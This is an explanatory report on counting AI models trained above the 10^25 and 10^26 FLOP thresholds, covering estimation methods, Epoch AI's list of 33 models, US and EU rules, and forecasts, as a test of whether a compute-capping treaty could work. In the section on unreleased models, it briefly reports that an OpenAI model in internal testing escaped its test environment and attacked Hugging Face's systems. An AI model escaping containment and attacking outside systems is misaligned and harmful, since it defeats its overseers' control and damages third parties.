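# Counting frontier AI training runs and the holders of computing power as a measure of whether a treaty could work

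## Training compute, thresholds and the reason for counting actors

A training run is the computation that produces a new AI model. Thousands of chips process a very large body of text, images and other data, adjusting the model's numerical parameters, called weights, slightly at each step. The result is a base model, which the developer refines in further rounds of training, called fine-tuning. Governments that want rules for the most capable models have mostly identified them by the amount of computation in the training run, because a developer can estimate it before the run begins.

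People who propose an international agreement to limit advanced AI usually argue that it should be made soon, because few companies and states can carry out the largest training runs today and more will be able to later. Whether that argument works depends a good deal on what one counts.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and H100-equivalents

A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or multiplication. Third Way, a Washington think tank, likens compute to roughly the number of times the beads move on an abacus. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures computing speed.

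A total number of operations (FLOP) is easy to confuse with a speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies' detailed comparison of frontier AI rules, expands the "FLOPs" in American thresholds as operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the chip behind many large models of 2023 and 2024, is rated at about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. If a threshold of 10^26 were a speed, it would apply only to someone with about 100 billion H100s.

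Total and speed connect through time:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed per chip × utilization × seconds of training

Utilization is the share of the rated speed that a run achieves in practice. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) assumed 30–50% when they estimated training costs in *Tracking large-scale AI models*. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s with a combined rated speed of 10^20 FLOP/s need about 29 days to perform 10^26 FLOP and about three days to perform 10^25. A tenth as many chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little under ten months, so a limit on total compute doesn't determine the size of the cluster that can exceed it.

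AI chip fleets mix several generations of Nvidia chips with chips from Google, Amazon and others. To add them up, analysts convert each chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same rated speed. H100e measures potential speed and leaves out memory and networking, which affect how much of the rated speed a run can use. The conversion also depends on the number format, since an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center, which Amazon built for the developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has roughly 700,000 H100e. If the whole site worked on one run at 40% utilization, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in about four days.

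### Where 10^25 and 10^26 come from

The higher number entered policy with President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Under the order (Federal Register, 2023), companies had to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The order defined such a cluster partly by a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data center. It therefore used both total operations and operations per second as thresholds. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach the 10^26 total in just under twelve days.

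Both figures were stopgaps until the Secretary of Commerce wrote better definitions. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 when the order appeared, and that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. President Trump had already rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His June 2026 order on frontier models sets up voluntary oversight, under which companies may give the government access to a model before they deploy it.

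The European Union chose the lower number, which still applies. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which incorporates amendments up to 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, and may argue at the same time that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate smaller models on other criteria. Developers of models in this category must test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. European legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the threshold unchanged, according to a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made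 to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission can change the threshold without new primary legislation, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware.

The US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule exempted models with openly available weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, whatever its training compute. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not formally rescinded it, according to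 *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office.

American law on the subject now comes from the states. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, again sets the threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Under the statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes the original run and all later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes by the developer. A lab that uses 8×10^25 FLOP on a base model and 3×10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model under the California law, even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Those whose annual revenue, with affiliates, exceeds $500 million have heavier duties,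 such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reported in October that New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier laws. Maldonado finds the same 10^26 threshold in both laws and in a bipartisan House draft. That convergence may not last in its present form, because Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have a plan to override state AI laws for three years, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described in June.

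These laws use the threshold to decide who must disclose, test and report, and none of them forbids training a model, however large. Some treaty drafts would instead cap training compute. Compute is a rough proxy for capability, which does less harm in these laws than it would in a cap. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for either number. Better methods reach the same capability with less compute, developers can distill a large model into a small one that keeps much of its behavior, and newer reasoning models use much of their compute to answer questions after training has ended.

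### Why treaty proposals rest on chips

A training run needs algorithms, data and skilled people as well as chips. These other inputs are hard to regulate by agreement because algorithms and data can cross a border on a memory stick, and people can change employers. Chips are easier to keep track of because frontier training needs tens of thousands of specialized processors, along with buildings, power and cooling for them.

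Large training runs are also expensive. Rahman and colleagues put the cost of a 10^23 FLOP run at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at late 2023 cloud prices, which implies hundreds of millions for a 10^26 FLOP run at the same rates. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site has a capital cost of $35 billion (about $50,000 per H100e, including buildings) and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. A site that large is hard to hide, and Epoch AI tracks such sites through satellite images and permits.

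The supply chain for AI chips is also concentrated. A handful of companies design most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the bulk of them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines TSMC uses for its most advanced chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that goes into AI chips. States with control over these companies could in principle register each chip as it leaves the factory. China is building a parallel supply chain, with Huawei as its main chip designer, so production is less concentrated than it was, and an agreement that included China would need to cover Chinese factories under the same registration system.

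A register of chips would still not show what the chips were used for, because the chips that train models also serve customers and run experiments. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assumed that only 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 would go to training models for release. An inspector who knows that a building holds 100,000 H100s knows what its users could train there in a month, but finding out what they did train is harder.

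### Five things to count

The number of actors at the frontier depends on what one counts, which could be models, developers, chip owners, data-center sites or states. For example, an American lab might train two models above 10^26 FLOP in a year. It rents all its chips from three American cloud companies, which house them at four sites in the United States and one in the United Arab Emirates.

| Unit | Count for this lab | Where the number matters |
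|---|---|---|
| Models above the threshold | 2 | A regulator's caseload |
| Developers | 1 | Who decides to start a run |
| Chip owners | 3 | Who holds the hardware and its usage records |
| Data-center sites | 5 | Where inspectors would go |
| States | 1 or 2 | Who would have to sign |

The last row is ambiguous because a lab's headquarters and its chips can be in different countries. A treaty would have to specify which location counts.

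These numbers can also change independently. If the lab trains six models next year, the first row triples, but the other rows may not change. A startup that rents from the same three cloud companies adds a developer but no owner. If one of those companies builds a sixth site in Norway, the number of sites rises by one and the number of states may too, but the number of companies stays the same.

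Policymakers have chosen different units. California law puts duties on whoever trains the model, regardless of who owns the chips, while the 2023 order also covered whoever possessed a large cluster. CSIS notes that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have put obligations on compute providers too.

The most visible published figures are counts of models and shouldn't be read as counts of actors. Rahman and colleagues warned against this in 2024. They wrote that finding out which organizations could train large models would be useful but was outside their project, and that some labs may train large models without announcing them. Kumar and Manning partly connect the two counts by using training compute to set an upper limit on the number of developers. If the largest run of a year takes half of all the compute used to train that year's models, at most two developers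 can have trained at that scale. If it takes 5%, at most twenty can have done so. The true number may be far below this limit.

### The argument in premises

With the units apart, the argument for hurrying can be set down step by step:

1. Few actors can train frontier models.
2. Fewer actors make bargaining easier.
3. Fewer actors make monitoring easier.
4. The number of actors is rising.
5. So the chance of a workable treaty is shrinking.

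The word "actors" is a problem because it can mean something different in each premise. The claim about bargaining is most naturally about states, since states sign treaties. Monitoring is more about sites and chip owners, and the best-documented increase is in the number of models. Each premise could be true of the unit it concerns without the conclusion following.

A fixed threshold makes this worse. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a developer whose largest model took 10^25 FLOP passes 10^26 within a year and a half. The count above a fixed threshold would go up even if no newcomer ever entered the field. Kumar and Manning do expect newcomers, and in 2025 they named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples. (Microsoft had already hired away most of Inflection's staff the year before, so the traffic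 runs both ways.)

The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that nothing else improves in the meantime. Better inspection tools, or a scare that changes what governments want, could make a treaty more workable even if the number of actors grew.

"Workable" also covers three things: negotiation, whether the necessary parties can find terms that each prefers to no agreement; verification, whether each can learn in time that another has broken those terms; and enforcement, whether the response to a breach is severe enough to deter it. These can change separately. For example, a country with no large data centers adds a signature but almost nothing to inspect when it joins, whereas ten new sites in an existing member state only increase the number of inspections.

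The domestic rules already show some of this separation. California's Department of Technology must review the statute's definitions every year from 2027, and one criterion concerns only verification: whether outsiders can verify who falls under them. The Diffusion Framework had a legal text and a precise threshold, but it lapsed in practice when Commerce told its staff not to enforce it. A treaty would be more exposed to that kind of failure, because a government can halt a company's training run on its own soil, but no one has comparable authority over a government that breaks the agreement.

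## How models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are identified and counted

Developers seldom publish the training compute of their largest models, so the available counts rely on outside estimates, most of them from Epoch AI. Its public database held 3,731 models in November 2026 and included training compute figures for 1,429 of them (38%). Kumar and Manning used the same data for their forecast, so agreement between their forecast and Epoch's counts is only weak evidence that either is right.

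The most relevant figure comes from a separate list, for which Epoch AI looked specifically for models at or above 10^25 FLOP. The list has 33 entries, the newest from May 2025.

### Finding the candidates

Epoch AI began with companies that it knew to have enough hardware for a run of this size: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It reviewed all their recent releases and looked more briefly at other developers already in its database. (Anthropic is not among the seven, though five of its models made the list.)

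To find models from lesser-known labs, the search then covered the leaderboards of common benchmarks (standard tests with published scores), including MMLU, MATH, GPQA and Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. A model became a candidate if it scored at least as well as the lowest-scoring of three models already believed to be above 10^25 FLOP: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. The threshold was lower on two Chinese leaderboards, where any model that beat those known to be just under 10^25 FLOP qualified. The search also covered the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a repository of open models.

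Searching by score misses large models with poor results unless their developers are already under review. It can also make candidates of small, efficient models that score well, but the later compute estimate should remove them.

Searching only in English may also miss some models. For their 2024 dataset, Rahman and colleagues searched in 15 other languages as well and found many unfamiliar large models through the Chinese search engine Baidu. An automated search now looks for new releases every week, and Epoch AI says major models should normally enter the database within two weeks of release.

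### Estimating the compute

The easiest case is a developer that publishes the number, as Inflection did for Inflection-2 (10^25 FLOP). Otherwise the preferred method is to count the operations. For a language model with N parameters, trained on D tokens (words or pieces of words), the usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to these methods, explains where the 6 comes from. Running one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as much, which adds 4. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

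6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N is the number of parameters used per token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model above the threshold.

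If a developer keeps the model's size secret but some hardware details are public, analysts can estimate training compute from the chips used, training time and utilization. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is rated at about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the cluster could have performed about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days at full speed. Utilization of 30–50% gives 1.9 to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the listed GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10^25.

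For some models, the two methods can be checked against each other. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI estimates 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from chip-hours and 8.4 × 10^23 from parameters and tokens, a difference of 9%. With good information, the estimates are accurate enough to apply a threshold.

Compute estimates are much rougher when a developer discloses only a cost. Dividing the cost by a rental price gives chip-hours, which the hardware method converts to FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, for example, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's training compute this way, using prices from the cloud provider Scaleway. Anthropic's remark that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" yielded only a range, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

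As a last resort, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute that matches the model's score and takes the median across benchmarks. Because better methods let newer models score higher with the same compute, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

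Epoch AI tested this method on held-out models whose compute it knew, estimating each model's compute from its scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. If a model is estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the estimate is off by a factor of 2.2, the true figure could be 5 × 10^24 or 2.4 × 10^25. If it is off by a factor of 5.0, the true figure could be 2.2 × 10^24 or 5.5 × 10^25. Even an error of a factor of 1.1 could put the model down at the 10^25 threshold.

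The method looks less accurate near the threshold than the average suggests. Two of the test models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B (7.9 × 10^24 FLOP) and Meta's Llama 3 70B (6.3 × 10^24), were a little under 10^25. The method estimated them at 1.5 × 10^25 and 2.0 × 10^25, so it would have wrongly counted both. Five of the seven published comparisons are overestimates. The sample is small, but it gives some reason to think that benchmark-based entries close to the threshold include too many models rather than too few.

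### The 33 models

The table groups Epoch AI's list by developer. Numbers in parentheses are estimates in units of 10^25 FLOP, and entries without a number have no point estimate.

| Developer | High-precision | Low-precision | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | | GPT-4 (2.1), GPT-4 Turbo (2.2), GPT-4o (3.8), GPT-4.5 (6.4) | GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Sora |
| Google | | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0), Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6) | Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2, Veo 3 |
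| Anthropic | | Claude 3 Opus (1.6), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4) | Claude Sonnet 4 (5.0), Claude Opus 4 (15) |
| xAI | Grok 2 (3.0), Grok 3 (46) | | |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8), Llama 4 Behemoth (5.2) | | |
| Z.ai | GLM-4 (1.2) | GLM-4-Plus (3.6) | |
| Inflection | Inflection-2 (1.0) | Inflection-2.5 (1.0) | |
| Mistral | | Mistral Large (1.1), Mistral Large 2 (2.1) | |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro (2.5) | | |
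| Huawei | Pangu Ultra (1.1) | | |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B (1.8) | | |
| Aramco | | Metabrain (1.1) | |

Of the 33 models, 9 have high-precision compute estimates, 14 have low-precision estimates and 10 have speculative ones. The models come from 12 developers, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them. None of those 19 has a high-precision estimate, and they include all 10 models with speculative estimates.

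Epoch AI also identified 22 models that it thinks are below 10^25 FLOP but can't confidently rule out. Counting them all would raise the total to 55. The labels describe how well a model's training compute is known, and a poorly known amount can still be clearly above the threshold, so dropping the speculative entries wouldn't give a reliable minimum. The range for Claude Opus 4 runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, all of it above 10^25. Huawei's Pangu Ultra has a high-precision estimate of 1.1 × 10^25, but a fairly small error would put it below the threshold.

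Six entries have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and one of them, Inflection-2.5, is included because of a judgment call. Inflection said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on the listed estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10^25 because it assumed that Inflection-2.5, which outperformed Inflection-2, had used at least as much compute.

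Filtering the main database for models above 10^25 FLOP may not give the same 33 models. In a January 2025 snapshot, Epoch AI had left 11 benchmark-based estimates out of the dataset as too speculative, including those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By the database's own confidence scale, "confident" records should be accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within 10 and "speculative" ones within about 30. The actual training compute of a model with a "confident" record of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore be anywhere from 3.7 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25.

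### The count above 10^26

Two models on the list, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, have training compute estimates above 10^26 FLOP, at 4.6 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^26 respectively. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and the true figure could well be below 10^26.

xAI's Grok 4 came out in July 2025, too late for the list. In September 2026 Epoch AI still named it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate of its resources, 246 million H100-hours at a cost of $490 million, relies on what Epoch AI calls often vague statements by xAI, together with an assumption about how far the company scaled up from Grok 3. The published figures fit together only loosely. At 30–50% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 246 million H100-hours yield 2.7 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and reaching 5 × 10^26 would take about 56%.

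The lower part of that range may be more likely. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Chips usually achieve lower utilization in reinforcement learning than in ordinary training, because the model spends much of the time generating answers. All these figures are still well above 10^26 FLOP. Some observers have suggested that xAI reached 10^27, but Transformer calls this dubious.

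It is harder to tell whether GPT-5 exceeded 10^26 FLOP. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI argues that OpenAI took a smaller base model and put more effort into post-training, the stages after the initial run. If GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, as listed, then GPT-5 was below 10^26. But Epoch AI also puts GPT-4.5's training cost at roughly $500 million, only slightly below Grok 4's. At the same compute per dollar as Grok 4, GPT-4.5 would have taken several times 10^26 FLOP, so it may belong above the threshold. GPT-5 was probably still below 10^26, since Epoch AI finds in the same article that most leading models up to September 2025 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

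Less is publicly known about the training compute of newer models. Epoch AI tracks models that set records on its capabilities index, including Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, several versions of GPT-5, and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in September 2026, so each of these models must have either no compute estimate or one below Grok 4's. A forum discussion, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, suggests that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 probably used 10 to 25 times the compute of GPT-4, which would be 2 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is an informed guess based on the hardware of the time.

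Public estimates therefore suggest that about three models exceed 10^26 FLOP, though one of them is doubtful, and two more do if the forum estimate is right. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* published ten analyses from 18 September to 3 December 2026, but none updates the count of models above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

### What counts as one model

A count also needs a rule for when to treat two models as one. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts distinct training runs. It counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Likewise, the many fine-tuned variants of Llama 3.1 405B add nothing to the list of 33. Without such a rule, the total would depend on how many people fine-tuned Llama.

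The rule is hard to apply to OpenAI's reasoning models. The list has separate entries for o1 and o3, although Epoch AI thinks it likely that OpenAI built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, treating o1 and o3 like DeepSeek-R1 would remove both from the count. OpenAI has not disclosed enough to determine whether it was.

Regulators do not have to use this rule, and they have their own reasons to care about modified models. California's law adds the compute used in later training to that of the original run. The European Commission (2025) had its Joint Research Centre convene outside experts, who produced six reports, including one on compute thresholds and one on classifying modified models.

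Reasoning models also make training compute harder to define. Epoch AI notes that until recently most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining (the initial run) as in post-training, so leaving out post-training changed the total by only about 1%. If a developer uses equal amounts for both, leaving it out halves the total. The benchmark method does not solve this problem, because reasoning models get part of their performance from extra computation when they answer. According to Epoch AI, the database has a separate figure for fine-tuning compute in only 260 of its 3,731 records.

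Hardware-based estimates are also less reliable for reinforcement learning, because each chip-hour yields fewer operations than in pretraining. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilization of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. Someone who knew only the total chip-hours and applied the pretraining rate to all of them could overestimate the compute considerably.

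A developer can train a smaller model on synthetic data generated by a larger one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger. Counting it would put some models that used little compute themselves above 10^25 FLOP, but leaving it out would let a developer keep a model under a threshold by doing the compute-intensive work in another model first.

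Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's video generator Movie Gen, which Meta reported used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI included Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 because they performed better and their developers had more hardware. The Chinese video models Kling and Seedance also perform well, but their developers have less hardware, and they are among the 22 unresolved cases. The reasoning is plausible, but a better algorithm could also explain better performance. Denain and Wu put the training cost of MiniMax's Hailuo 02, another Chinese video model, at $5 million to $51 million. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilization, that is roughly 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes the 10^25 threshold.

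The count misses models that developers never announce. It includes one model that had not been released, Llama 4 Behemoth, because Meta had described it while it was still in training. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that it never released. In principle, $4.5 billion would pay for nine training runs as expensive as Grok 4's, though much of it surely went to smaller experiments.

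There is some evidence against a large hidden population in that period. Denain and Wu think it likely that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai either released their largest models in 2025 or built their unreleased commercial models on the same bases as released ones. This evidence is less reassuring about 2026. That summer, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. According to Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* ("When unreleased AI models come into the law's view", 2026), the model was in internal testing and OpenAI had no plan to release it. The EU's AI Act, according to the commentary, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A similar exclusion would be a serious gap in a treaty that caps training, because a run breaches a cap whether or not anyone releases the result.

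### Official counts

Governments could in principle replace these estimates with developers' declarations. In the EU, developers must already notify the Commission when a model meets the 10^25 condition. The Commission must also publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of intellectual property and trade secrets (myctrl.tools, *Article 52.6*). As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list.

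The Commission's AI Office has begun collecting information, however. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports that more than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the Commission has not named them all. This is the closest thing to an official European figure, but it counts companies that provide general-purpose models, and some of them may have no model above 10^25 FLOP, so it isn't comparable with the count of 12 developers on the list.

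Under the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, the Commission must keep confidential the documentation it obtains from developers of systemic-risk models. It could therefore know the count much better than anyone who relies on public data.

There is no known official count of the frontier developers covered by California's SB 53. Based on estimates of their models' training compute, xAI is above the law's 10^26 FLOP threshold and Anthropic probably is. The true number of covered developers is likely higher, since the law also covers those that have only begun a training run of that size.

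### Whether the count is now a lower bound

Disclosure of training compute has fallen among the largest models, but not everywhere. In 2023, 44 of the 70 notable base models in the database had a compute figure, and Epoch AI finds that the number of models with a figure has grown 18% a year since 2010, against 12% for all models. But the estimates are speculative for all six of the listed models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March and May 2025. xAI may be prominent above 10^26 FLOP partly because it says more about its hardware than those companies do.

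The count of 33 could be too high or too low for mid-2025, because it may include a few models that belong below 10^25 FLOP, and some of the 22 unresolved models may belong above it. For December 2026, 33 is almost certainly a lower bound, because it leaves out about 18 months of releases. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that developers announced roughly two models above 10^25 FLOP a month during 2024. Even if that pace never rose, the total would now be around 70, and the original list would need an implausible number of errors to offset the difference.

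The count above 10^26 FLOP is a weaker lower bound, since it depends on a handful of models and on what xAI chose to disclose. By September 2026, Grok 4 had been the largest known run for 14 months, although training compute at the frontier had been growing about fivefold a year. This may partly reflect a real pause in the growth of training runs. Transformer reports that companies were short of chips and found post-training a cheaper way to improve their models, and that Josh You of Epoch AI expected no 10^27 FLOP pretraining run until 2027. But the public record would look the same if a developer had trained a larger model without disclosing its compute.

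Rising lower bounds on the number of models above the thresholds are good evidence that more models are crossing them, but poor evidence that few have crossed so far. To rely on the number being small when judging whether a treaty could work, a government would need declarations from developers or records from the owners of the chips.

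## Forecasts of the number of models above a threshold

Two projections from the spring of 2025 estimate how many models will pass the compute thresholds. Kumar and Manning published one in April that runs to 2028, and Epoch AI published another five weeks later that runs to 2030. In both, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP grows from a handful to dozens within about three years. Both use Epoch AI's data, but their methods are quite different.

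### How the projections work

Kumar and Manning project how much computing AI developers will do in total each year, subtract the part that goes to experiments and to serving users, and divide the rest among models of different sizes. For example, suppose developers use 10^28 FLOP in a year to train models for release. If 30% of it goes to models of about 10^27 FLOP each, that is enough for three models. If another 20% goes to models of about 10^26 FLOP each, that is enough for twenty more. The same total therefore produces fewer models when a larger share of it goes to the largest ones.

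Epoch AI starts with the largest training run and works down to smaller ones. It calculates the size of the largest run from the investment in the cluster, the computing speed that a dollar buys, and the length of the run. It put the investment at about $3 billion at the start of 2025. At $36,000 per H100, the middle of Epoch AI's price range with servers and networking included, that buys about 83,000 chips. Running for 100 days at 40% utilization, they perform about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, somewhat less than the estimate for Grok 3. Each year in the median scenario, investment triples, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much speed, and runs get about 13% longer. Multiplied together, these increases come close to the 4.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI finds in the historical record.

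The other three inputs determine how many models there are below the largest. They are the number of notable models per year (those that set a record, attract many citations or users, or are historically important), the number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the distribution of training compute between 2010 and 2024. Epoch AI adjusts this historical distribution to fit the assumed number of models near the largest in compute, randomly draws each year's models from it, and counts those above the threshold.

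The three scenarios differ in three of the six inputs:

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models per year in 2030 | Models near the largest run in 2030 | Total above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

Because this method has no overall budget, Epoch AI had to check afterwards whether the world could supply so much computing. Early versions of the median and aggressive scenarios needed too much electricity, so it reduced the investment in both. The aggressive scenario still needs about 700 gigawatts for training in 2030, when Epoch AI expects all AI data centers to have around 100. Epoch AI calls this plausible but unlikely, which seems generous, so the figure of 528 is better read as a ceiling.

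### The results side by side

Both projections give a figure for the turn of 2027, and there they nearly agree.

| Models above 10^26 FLOP | Kumar and Manning: median (90% interval) | Epoch AI: median (outer scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) |
| Start of 2028 | | 80 |
| End of 2028 | 81 (45–148) | |
| Start of 2030 | | over 200 (about 60–500) |

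Kumar and Manning give the true number a 90% chance of falling within their ranges, while Epoch AI chose its outer scenarios as plausible extremes and assigned them no probability. The medians also diverge after 2026, with Epoch AI's reaching 80 about a year before Kumar and Manning's. Epoch AI counts only notable models, which should if anything lower its figures, so the gap comes from the assumptions about growth or distribution.

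Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI expects over 100 trained with more than 10^27 FLOP by 2030.

Epoch AI tested its method by using data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models above four high thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by five models on average, or by 8.5 when it used data only up to 2019. These errors are reasonable for the larger counts, but an error of five is large when the expected number is ten. The test also extrapolated training compute directly instead of deriving it from investment, so it provides little evidence about the investment assumptions.

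### Why a fixed threshold captures more and more models

When Grok 3 came out in February 2025, 10^26 FLOP was about a fifth of the largest known training run. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, the same threshold is about 1% of it two years later. Most models are far smaller than the largest one, so many more of them exceed the threshold as it shrinks relative to the largest run. In Epoch AI's median scenario, 10^26 FLOP goes from the frontier in 2025 to average in 2030. Growth in the total number of models raises the count further, and a cumulative count can't fall.

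A frontier-relative threshold rises with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning also count the models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, and their median forecast is 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. This count is annual, so it isn't directly comparable with the cumulative 81. Their medians for the fixed 10^26 threshold imply roughly 57 new models across 2027 and 2028, or about 28 a year. By then, a regulator using the fixed threshold would have about twice as many new cases a year as one using the relative threshold, and the gap would keep growing.

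How many models will be near the largest run each year is less certain than whether that number will stay flat. Epoch AI uses the same cut-off of one tenth of the largest run, but finds a historical median of only three models a year, and its scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56.

The European Union has kept its fixed threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

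Treaty proposals also use fixed numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify compute thresholds. One would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27. A frontier-relative threshold would make little sense as a cap, because if everyone obeyed it, the largest run to date would stop growing and so would the threshold.

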